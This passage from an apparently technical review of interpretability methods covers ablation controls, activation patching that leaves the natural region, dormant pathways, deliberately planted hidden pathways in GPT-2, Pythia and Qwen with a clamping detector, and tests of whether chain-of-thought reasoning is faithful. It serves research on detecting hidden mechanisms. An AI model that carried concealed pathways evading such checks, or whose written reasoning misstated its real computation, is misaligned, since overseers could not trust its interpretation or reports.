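Changing only the rule improved the simple method from slightly better than guessing to moderately good. The gap is stable across sets of prompts, but the scores are imprecise because there are only eight heads to find. For example, another method's score of 0.665 had a 95% interval from 0.471 to 0.828. Asking a better question improved the scores more than changing the rule did, and ranking by growth did well under all four rules.

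Removing three heads puts the network in an unfamiliar state, so the growth might have been a reaction to any large disturbance. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 whose removal best matched the original removal in damage to task performance, change in the output and depth in the network. The method's score fell to 0.40 with these sets, so the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads.

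Other conclusions hold when the rule changes. Li and Subramani extracted circuits, meaning small sets of components that account for a behaviour, for six tasks in five language models. They zeroed each circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing a random set with the same number and types of components. They needed this control because zeroing a tenth of a network would lower accuracy on almost any task. If a model's accuracy is 80% normally, 60% after the random set is zeroed and 20% after the circuit is zeroed, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5.

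Circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were mostly necessary by this measure, but not specific to their tasks. With one method of choosing the components, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. This agreement supports using zero ablation for broad comparisons like this one, where every condition suffers from the same distortion, but it is weaker evidence that zero ablation accurately measures the effect of any one component.

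### Size-matched controls

Kousar and Zia ask whether an ablation does damage because it removes what the component computed or merely because it moves the network's running sum that far at that point. They studied MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process the pieces of an image in sequence. Replacing a block's output x with the mean adds the vector Δ = mean − x to the running sum. Their first control instead adds the numbers in Δ in a shuffled order. If Δ is (3, 0, −1), a shuffled version is (0, −1, 3), which has the same length, √10, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. A second control keeps each number in place but flips some of the signs, for example giving (−3, 0, −1).

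On 50,000 photographs, the real and shuffled changes reduced the smallest MambaVision model's accuracy by almost the same amount. The difference averaged −0.016 percentage points over its 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Ordinary ablation reduced accuracy by an average of 0.49 points for the attention blocks and 0.18 for the Mamba blocks. The controls suggest that this gap arises because the network is more fragile at the attention blocks' positions. Without them, the gap would have looked like evidence that the attention blocks compute something more important.

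The same test did find differences in two transformers without Mamba blocks, where real ablations were worse than their controls by up to 4.2 points in one and up to 1.0 in the other. But single blocks matter much more in those models. The ratio of content effects to total damage was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision model, close to the 0.24 in one transformer and far below the 0.91 in the other.

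A shuffled change can be more unnatural than the ablation it is meant to match, because it may put large values in coordinates that are normally small. In the first layer of one transformer, the shuffled control caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. This is why Kousar and Zia added the sign-flip control, which gave nearly the same average result on MambaVision. They also tried resampling, which did more damage than replacing with the mean in seven of the 12 blocks, even though the replacements were real activations. They point out that resampling makes a larger change. A coordinate with variance σ² has an average squared distance of σ² from its mean and 2σ² from an independent draw, so a resampled value is typically √2 ≈ 1.41 times as far away.

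Testing blocks one at a time also missed their combined effect. Removing all six attention blocks together had 7.0 times the summed effect of removing each one separately, whereas the ratio for the best-matched shuffled control was 2.5. The contents of the blocks clearly mattered, but when any one block was removed, the others compensated.

### Matching the donor to the recipient

Among the attention heads in AION-1's first block, Head 1 best encoded how spread out a galaxy looks. Spread helps the model estimate redshift, yet when Zhang and colleagues set Head 1's output to zero, R² changed by less than 0.002. The head never outputs zero on real galaxies, so they repeated the test with outputs it produces on real galaxies.

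They took the most compact fifth and the most spread-out fifth of the test galaxies, and paired galaxies from the two groups whose true redshifts differed by at most 0.005. For each pair, they recorded Head 1's output on one galaxy (the donor), inserted it at all 585 token positions in the model's run on the other (the recipient), and measured how far the predicted redshift moved towards the donor's. Because the pairs were matched on redshift, the two galaxies' Head 1 outputs differed mainly in the property under test. They also patched each of 320 galaxies with its own Head 1 output, which reproduced the original predictions exactly and ruled out a simple programming error.

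A slope of 1 would mean that patching Head 1 moved the prediction all the way to the donor's, and a slope of 0 would mean that it didn't move the prediction towards the donor's at all. The slopes were 0.008 for compact donors and 0.003 for spread-out ones, from almost 1,600 pairs each. Because this null result agrees with zero ablation, it is unlikely to be an artefact of an unnatural value. The null result doesn't show that the model ignores spread, because the other 11 heads in the block together encoded it about as well as Head 1 did. The patched state also still combined one head's output from one galaxy with 11 heads' outputs from another, a problem that matched donors reduce but don't remove.

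### Why patching leaves the natural region

Grant and colleagues show that such mixtures are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Combining the first coordinate of c + u with the second coordinate of c + v gives c + (u₁, v₂), and its squared distance from the centre is

u₁² + v₂²

The patched point leaves the disc whenever its distance from the centre exceeds r. The largest possible distance is √2·r, as in the earlier example of (1, 1) and a circle of radius 1. Patching points nearer the middle may give a point that stays inside. For example, with r = 1, u = (0.5, 0) and v = (0, 0.5), the patched point is 0.71 from the centre. But a researcher who patches enough pairs will eventually produce a point outside the disc.

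The proof for other shapes builds a target one coordinate at a time. If patching never left the natural region, repeated patches could assemble any combination of naturally occurring coordinate values, so the region would have to contain every such combination.

They then measured the effect in language models with about seven or eight billion parameters, using three methods.

**Mean-difference patching** adds the vector μ_A − μ_B, the average activation for condition A minus the average for condition B, to turn a case of B into a case of A.

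**Sparse autoencoders** are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuild the activation from that list. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. They can change a feature's value before rebuilding the activation, but Grant and colleagues tested only rebuilding with the features unchanged.

**Distributed alignment search** (DAS) tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. It learns an invertible matrix W that turns an activation h into z = Wh, where separate blocks of z are supposed to hold the algorithm's variables. The researcher replaces one block of z with the same block from another run, then converts back with W⁻¹. Suppose z consists of the sum and difference of two coordinates. The activation (3, 1) has sum 4 and difference 2, and (1, 5) has sum 6 and difference −4. Putting the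 second sum into the first activation gives sum 6 and difference 2, which is (4, 2). Training adjusts W to make these swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts, while the model's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted output.

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must travel to match the other. Turning the points 0 and 1 into 0 and 3, for example, moves one point by 0 and the other by 2, an average of 1. With all three methods, the altered activations were farther from a natural set than two natural sets were from each other. For autoencoders, the activations had shifted before anyone edited a feature. Grant and colleagues stress that the methods' conclusions may still be right, depending on how the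 difference affects the later layers.

### Harmless divergence

A divergence is harmless if later computation ignores it. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the ignored changes form the null space, the set of vectors v with Wv = 0, since

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

If W is the single row (1, 1), then v = (1, −1) is in its null space. Adding v to (2, 3) gives (3, 2), and W maps both to 5. Grant and colleagues extend the definition to any later computation ψ and set of natural activations X. Their behavioural null space contains every v such that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X.

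A change outside this space can be harmless too. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one value, which is naturally large and positive whenever a second value is large. Patching in a small positive number for the first value while the second is large creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign stays the same, so the output does too.

### Pernicious divergence

A pernicious divergence triggers computation that the network does not use on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct several small examples. In the simplest, a decision depends on the sign of

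y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel and never affect the decision. Take the natural activations (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying h₂ from the second to the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision flips just as it would if h₂ held the relevant information, although the network really decides by h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

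Their main example uses mean-difference patching. Three units receive an activation with four coordinates, and each outputs zero if its sum is negative:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the three units' outputs add up to more than zero. Class A has the natural activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which switch on unit 1 and unit 2 respectively. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on none of the units. Unit 3 is off in all four cases.

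The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero, but unit 3 now outputs 0.5, which changes the answer to A. This is the result the researcher predicted, but it comes from a unit that no natural input activates.

When Grant and colleagues moved the patched point to the nearest point in the convex hull of the A activations, the network no longer classified it as A. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the flip, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, which no natural input produces either. The network does not classify that average as A, so the result would have been the same whether or not the original patch was sound.

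A patch can look safe and still change the network's behaviour in other contexts. Grant and colleagues show this by adding a third answer, C, to the example. Its score is the output of unit 3 plus a number v that represents the context, minus 1. For the patched activation, A scores 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5, so the answer is A whenever v is below 0.75. At v = 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins, whereas on natural activations it would score −0.1 and lose. A researcher who tested only low values of v would miss this change, which they call a dormant behavioural change, and nobody can test every context. Researchers disagree about how often trained networks contain dormant pathways that a patch could trigger.

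### Training interventions to stay close

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. After each swap, the altered activation ĥ is supposed to represent certain values of the algorithm's variables. They collect natural activations that really have those values, average them to get a target h_CL (for "counterfactual latent"), and penalise the distance from it:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

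The cosine measures how closely the directions of the two vectors match. The total loss is ε·L_CL + L_DAS, where L_DAS is lower when swaps produce the predicted output and ε sets the strength of the penalty L_CL. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy.

They also tried a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions DAS identifies as causal, using a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes. Training on this penalty alone reduced the distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 runs, a larger distance in training was correlated with lower accuracy on those classes.

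High accuracy therefore hid a difference in quality that appeared only in new cases, which is a practical reason to measure divergence. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. The penalty's target is also an average, so it may lie outside the natural region when that region is curved.

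### Harm depends on the claim

Grant and colleagues give an approximate procedure for separating harmless from pernicious divergences in settings where only changes in the behavioural null space count as harmless. They warn that it can fail, especially where dormant behavioural changes are likely. They argue that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made, and they have no principled method that works for every claim. The change from (2, 3) to (3, 2) is harmless to the claim that the layer outputs 5, but harmful to a claim about how much each coordinate contributes. A researcher may also change the null space deliberately to check that the network ignores it.

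Similarly, the patch that switches on unit 3 shows that adding the mean difference makes this network answer A in the contexts tested, which may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. It does not support the claim that the network normally recognises class A by moving along that direction, because the answer came from a unit that class A never uses. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and repeat their interventions in varied contexts.

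## Patches that give the right answer by the wrong route

Grant and colleagues built by hand the networks in which a patch gave the expected answer through an unused unit. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already argued that the same thing happens in real language models when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a direction of length one, the patch changes the recipient's activation only along v:

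patched = recipient + (donor · v − recipient · v) v

### An ignored direction plus a dormant one

Suppose a network should output whatever number x it receives. One of its components has an activation with two coordinates, (h₁, h₂), where h₁ always equals x and h₂ is always 0. Later layers ignore h₁ but would respond to h₂, while x reaches the output through a separate connection:

output = x + 2h₂

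The component contributes nothing on any natural input. A researcher patches from a donor run with x = 5 and activation (5, 0) into a recipient run with x = 1 and activation (1, 0).

| Copied from the donor | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | (5, 0) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both coordinates | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | 5 |

Along the diagonal, the two activations differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each coordinate. The output becomes 1 + 2 · 2 = 5, the same as the donor's. But the patch took the difference between the two inputs from h₁, which later layers ignore, and used it to change h₂, which is constant on natural inputs. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. A researcher who tried only this direction would wrongly conclude that the component carries x to the output.

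Transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix that returns 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the block's activation have no effect on later layers.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the Mary-and-John task. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, that later heads read this signal, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in that block and another in the running sum after layer 8, each chosen so that patching it would make the model prefer the wrong name. They then measured the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100% the model favors neither name, and above 100% it favors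 the wrong one.

| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running sum, where no direction is wholly ignored, they removed the part that three important attention heads do not read, and the patch's effect hardly changed. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect disappeared, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the search can work even in a block that has learned nothing about names.

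Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the pattern in GPT-2 XL, where a patch in one direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. The same mathematics may explain other researchers' finding that ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by adding a simple correction to one block's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, over a range of layers, ROME's edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along one direction, which can succeed through a dormant pathway regardless of where the fact is stored.

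### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them developed. They largely reproduced the measurements on the name task but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in some directions that don't affect later layers, so a direction that represents a variable well will often have a component that doesn't affect them either. They regard the effects of patching such a direction as facts about the network's geometry.

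They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. In the version of the small network that both papers use, the separate connection is a third unit, h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Patching h₃ alone, along the direction (0, 0, 1), is the obviously correct way to change x. Removing the part of this direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction looks illusory by this test.

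The counterexample depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to unit length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss. The misleading diagonal direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has a single output, which only one direction affects. This small network is therefore weak evidence about whether the test works in GPT-2, where the matrix after the block takes a 768-dimensional input.

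Their argument about interpretation is stronger. Since 2h₂ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), one can rewrite the two-coordinate example as

output = x + (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂)

On natural inputs this is x + x − x. The component seems to hold two copies of x that cancel, and the diagonal patch changes only one of them. Both descriptions fit every natural run. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between them is arbitrary in the small network, but find the cancelling description implausible for language models, where it would require nearly perfect cancellation in every feed-forward block between two communicating components. The experiment with random weights also suggests that such directions exist whatever the block has learned.

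The papers also differ on the size of the effect. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a percentage of the logit difference can be misleading. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference but has no meaningful effect. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so removing 46.7% of it would cut the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one component, though too small to change most answers.

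Their criticism of the experiment on facts is more damaging. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction could succeed just by forcing one particular answer, and it probably would not work for other facts. The name experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

The name experiment is good evidence that a successful patch in this block does not show that the block carries the signal in ordinary runs. The evidence about how often patches mislead in this way is much weaker, since it comes from only two tasks, two GPT-2 models and a theoretical argument. Neither side could check its interpretation against a network whose true route was known.

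### Planting a known route

Liu and Chen created such a check by adding hidden pathways to the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their two tasks, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

Each pathway consists of 24 units placed a few layers after the patch. A unit measures the activation along some direction u and subtracts a threshold b:

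unit output = max(0, u · activation − b)

The threshold is slightly above the highest value the measurement reaches on any benchmark prompt. For example, if the measurement never exceeds 3 on those prompts and the threshold is 3.5, the unit outputs 0 on all of them, but outputs 1 if a patch raises the measurement to 4.5. Half the units measure directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch can trigger them by exaggerating an ordinary change. The others measure directions in which natural activations hardly vary. The four types of pathway differ in where the output goes.

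| Type | Where the output goes | What is unnatural when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write to the running sum | Units that are otherwise always off |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | The values of individual neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its usual range | Only the combination of values |

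For every patch, Liu and Chen compared the logit difference in favour of the donor's answer with the pathway switched on and off. A patch is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the donor's answer only with the pathway on, for example if the logit difference is 2 with the pathway on and −1 with it off. They call a patch pathway-dominated if the pathway supplies more than half of the final logit difference. A patch whose logit difference falls from 4 to 1.5 when the pathway is switched off meets this looser condition, although its answer stays the same.

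The whole study covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions. The configurations vary in model, task, patch location, pathway and seed, and some have no planted pathway, for comparison. The interventions include ordinary patches, mean-difference patches of varying strength and several versions of DAS.

### Clamping the later neurons

Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines what happens after the patch. For each feed-forward neuron in the later layers, the researcher records the range of values it takes in natural runs that give the same answer as the patched run, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. The researcher then repeats the patched run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range. If LD is the logit difference after the patch, LD_clamped is the value with the neurons restricted, and s is the sign of LD, then

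score = max(0, s · (LD − LD_clamped)) / typical natural margin

Suppose a patch gives a logit difference of 3, clamping changes it to −1, and natural runs typically have a margin of 4. The score is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, so the decision depended heavily on values that natural runs do not produce. If clamping instead lowers the difference only from 3 to 2.8, the score is 0.05. A change in the activation scores zero if it has no effect on later layers, however large it is. In Grant and colleagues' example, clamping would turn off the unit that is inactive on all natural inputs, and the answer would return to B.

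Liu and Chen first tried the detector on a small artificial network. They set each measure's threshold to catch 90% of the patches that depended on a planted pathway. At those thresholds, nearest-neighbour distance also flagged 94.8% of harmless changes and local principal components flagged 93.2%, while the clamping score flagged none.

In the language models, they tested how well each measure separates wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs over all models and tasks. As before, guessing scores 0.5, and a lower value means the measure tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

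| Measure | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local principal components | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour distance and local principal components scored below 0.5 for every model and type of pathway. Wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger push. The two measures did better, reaching as high as 0.84, when Liu and Chen included failed patches and tried to identify every pathway-dominated one. But a researcher interpreting a successful patch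 needs to know whether that success is genuine.

The high clamping scores partly reflect the design of the test. Clamping switches the silent units off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They describe the three easier types as a sanity check. The scores are also less stable than they appear from the averages. Pooling the patches on GPT-2's pronoun task instead of averaging over configurations lowers the range for the three easier types to 0.68–0.77. In one configuration, rerunning the same code on different hardware changed the clamping AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

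In-range pathways are harder to detect because clamping each neuron separately misses unnatural combinations. An improved version of the method first projects each later layer's activation onto the local surface formed by similar natural activations. It scored 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but only 0.57 on GPT-2's pronoun task and 0.48 on Qwen's. No method in the study reliably detects in-range pathways.

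### Why optimised patches are riskier

A method such as DAS searches for a direction that produces the desired output, and nothing in that search favors the model's usual route. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained the three easier types of pathway. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes were pathway-dominated in every model. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. They attribute GPT-2's low share to the strong natural signal for that task, which gives DAS a good alternative to the pathways.

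Liu and Chen also kept DAS from using the main natural signal by excluding the 32 directions in which activations vary most and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On GPT-2's pronoun task, the restricted search still succeeded on 12–26% of examples, and every one of those successes was pathway-dominated. A high interchange accuracy therefore cannot show by itself that DAS found the model's own mechanism. The experiment shows how DAS behaves when an easy alternative exists, but Liu and Chen chose how strongly the pathways affect the answer, so it doesn't show how often training produces such an alternative.

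### Models without planted pathways

To answer that question, they applied the detector to unmodified models and counted successful patches with a clamping score above 1, meaning that the unnatural values supplied more than a typical natural margin. The rate of such cases was at most 0.8% in every model and task for full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS.

Restricted DAS gave a similar result in Pythia-6.9B. With only the DAS direction and one main direction of variation excluded, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues, because the natural signal apparently is spread across many directions and a search can find another part of it.

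Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1. All of these came from patches at the last token, which pushed normally active neurons outside their usual ranges instead of activating normally inactive ones. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, there is no way to confirm which route the model used. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which would inflate the score.

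The low rates do not rule out hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the three easier types, but at most 2.6% for the in-range type. The detector also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention.

Another reason these results leave much of the original dispute open is that Liu and Chen patched the running sum, whereas misleading directions were predicted to be common inside feed-forward blocks. Both sides would expect a low rate of misleading directions in the running sum, where Makelov and colleagues recommend patching because every earlier component must write to it.

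### Keeping edits near natural activations

One possible remedy is to correct an edited activation before the network continues. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic samples by gradually removing noise, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a language model. To correct an edited activation z, they mix it with random noise ε:

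mixture = ½z + ½ε

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 small steps. The noise hides fine detail, which the model replaces with detail typical of natural activations. The larger features of the edit should remain.

Their diffusion model reproduces natural activations well. Passing an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's activations through it raised Llama's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. When they steered the model towards a concept, the correction made the text more fluent at the same strength of concept, as scored by another language model.

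A perfect correction would solve the problem in the two-coordinate example. Natural activations all have h₂ = 0, so the correction would move the patched point (3, 2) back to (3, 0) and return the output to 1. The planted pathways are harder because many of the misleading patches were already close to natural activations. A correction could leave those unchanged and alter genuine patches that had moved farther away. The diffusion model also treats each activation separately, without the surrounding text, so its result may be natural for some other prompt but inconsistent with the rest of the current run. Luo and colleagues measured fluency and concept strength, neither of which shows which route the model used.

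Another approach plans the edit to follow the natural region from the start. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked a Llama model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve formed a loop with the days in weekly order.

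Ordinary steering follows a straight line between two average activations. On an idealised circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, so the midpoint of the line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any natural activation. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along such lines, the model's probability jumped between distant days, but when they steered along the fitted curve, it moved through the days in order. Over four tasks, steering along the curve gave outputs that were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs, by their measure, than steering along the line.

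In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model read numbers drawn from a normal distribution and learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions much more spread out on the way, although the spread was the same at both ends. Steering along the curve formed by the model's representations largely avoided this. Someone who used only straight lines might wrongly infer that the model cannot change its estimate of the mean without becoming less certain.

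Manifold steering needs a concept whose natural values a researcher can list and arrange, such as days, ages or positions on a grid. It is also judged by whether outputs look natural, and they can look natural even when the steering works through the wrong mechanism. Wurgaft and colleagues offer some evidence against this worry. When they searched for activations that would produce natural sequences of outputs, the activations they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. But they confined the search to the 32 directions in which the task's natural activations vary most, which excludes many of the places where a dormant pathway could be.

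Liu and Chen tested a remedy that acts on the later layers instead. While training DAS on GPT-2, they penalised directions that made later feed-forward activations unnatural for the intended answer. On the pronoun task, with the three easier types of pathway, the penalty cut the pathway-dominated share of DAS's successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell slightly, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they also excluded the main natural signal. With that restriction, DAS succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. The penalty therefore helps only when the search can reach the genuine mechanism.

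### Sorting patches by distance and effect

Some software already labels patches as harmless or pernicious. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying the internal workings of reward models. Its patching tool copies activations between a preferred and a rejected response and measures the change in score. An optional check computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation from natural ones. When that distance is large, the tool labels the divergence harmless if the score hardly changes and pernicious if the change is large.

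Results from the planted pathways cast doubt on both parts of this rule. A misleading patch that stays close to natural activations never triggers the check, and Mahalanobis distance identified such patches with an AUROC as low as 0.28. A large effect does not distinguish genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because both change the answer. The rule would also label a genuine patch pernicious if it had to move the activation far. Liu and Chen tested language models choosing between two words, so the figures may differ for reward models, but the reasoning does not depend on the kind of output. Nadaf describes the check as a partial mitigation.

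One of the library's own results shows why a better check would be useful. On a helpfulness example, patching the first feed-forward block of the Skywork reward model changed the score by 30.3 points, compared with an average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses in that category. Nadaf takes such effects as a sign that later layers cannot make up for damage to early ones. But the tool copies activations position by position between two differently worded responses, so the patched run combines one response's words with the other's early processing. Some of the 30 points may come from that mixture. Clamping the later neurons to their natural ranges would test this more directly than measuring how far the patched activation had moved.

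## Deleting and editing the text a model reads

Anyone who can prompt a language model can change the text it reads, without access to the weights. The model then continues from the edited text, and may ignore the change, repair it or build on it.

### Answering a question without seeing it

In a partial-input test, a researcher deletes part of a task and checks whether the model still succeeds. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. They used ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points.

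Researchers had usually taken this kind of success as a sign of a flawed dataset. In HellaSwag, for example, people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer. Older partial-input tests supported this interpretation fairly well because researchers trained a new model on the incomplete inputs. As with ROAR, this made the inputs familiar to the model, which could learn only from the part that remained. A large language model can also use what it learned from other data, so it has more ways to succeed.

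A model might, for instance, have memorised the benchmark. To test this, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but removed everything that distinguished the options, in one version by printing the correct answer four times. Only a model that remembered the right letter could then do well, and accuracy exceeded the baseline in only one case, by a small margin. This is limited evidence against memorisation, because a question with four identical options is a very strange input, and a model might fail to recall an answer that it would recall if given the original wording.

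The rival explanation is that the models infer the missing question. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as showing the options alone, and the model's own question worked better than a random one from the benchmark in 11 of 12 cases. They also checked 50 of LLaMA-2's correct answers on ARC by hand. In 43 of them, the invented question was answerable, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. They concluded that inferring the question explains some but not all of the models' success.

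In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers also read 180 chains of reasoning from three models. Some chains used shallow cues. For example, given the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen, but it failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. Other chains recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it answered incorrectly.

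That gap is weaker evidence for inference than it looks. A model could pick an option because of a shallow cue and then invent a question to suit it. The invented question would match the original more often when the option is right, even though the question played no part in the choice. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, also checks whether a model can guess the missing question, but its prompt asks for the answer before the question, so the check has the same problem.

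Results on legal questions also count against inferring the missing question as a general explanation. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that asking Amazon's Nova Pro to reason step by step did not improve its accuracy without the question (22.8%, compared with 25.5% for direct answers). DeepSeek R1 wrote an average of 1,363 tokens per item and scored 23.1%, no better than chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% on the same 400 items. These results do not rule inference out, because a model could infer a question without writing anything down. They also show that a set of options can appear free of leaks when tested with one model but not with another.

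A high score without the question therefore shows that the options contain information this model can use, but not that the model ignores the question when it has one. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy on ARC and MMLU was much higher with the question than without it. The concern is more serious for SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where three models that answered without reasoning scored about the same either way. Deleting the question from a reward model's input creates a similar ambiguity.

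### Cutting short or corrupting written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out first, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

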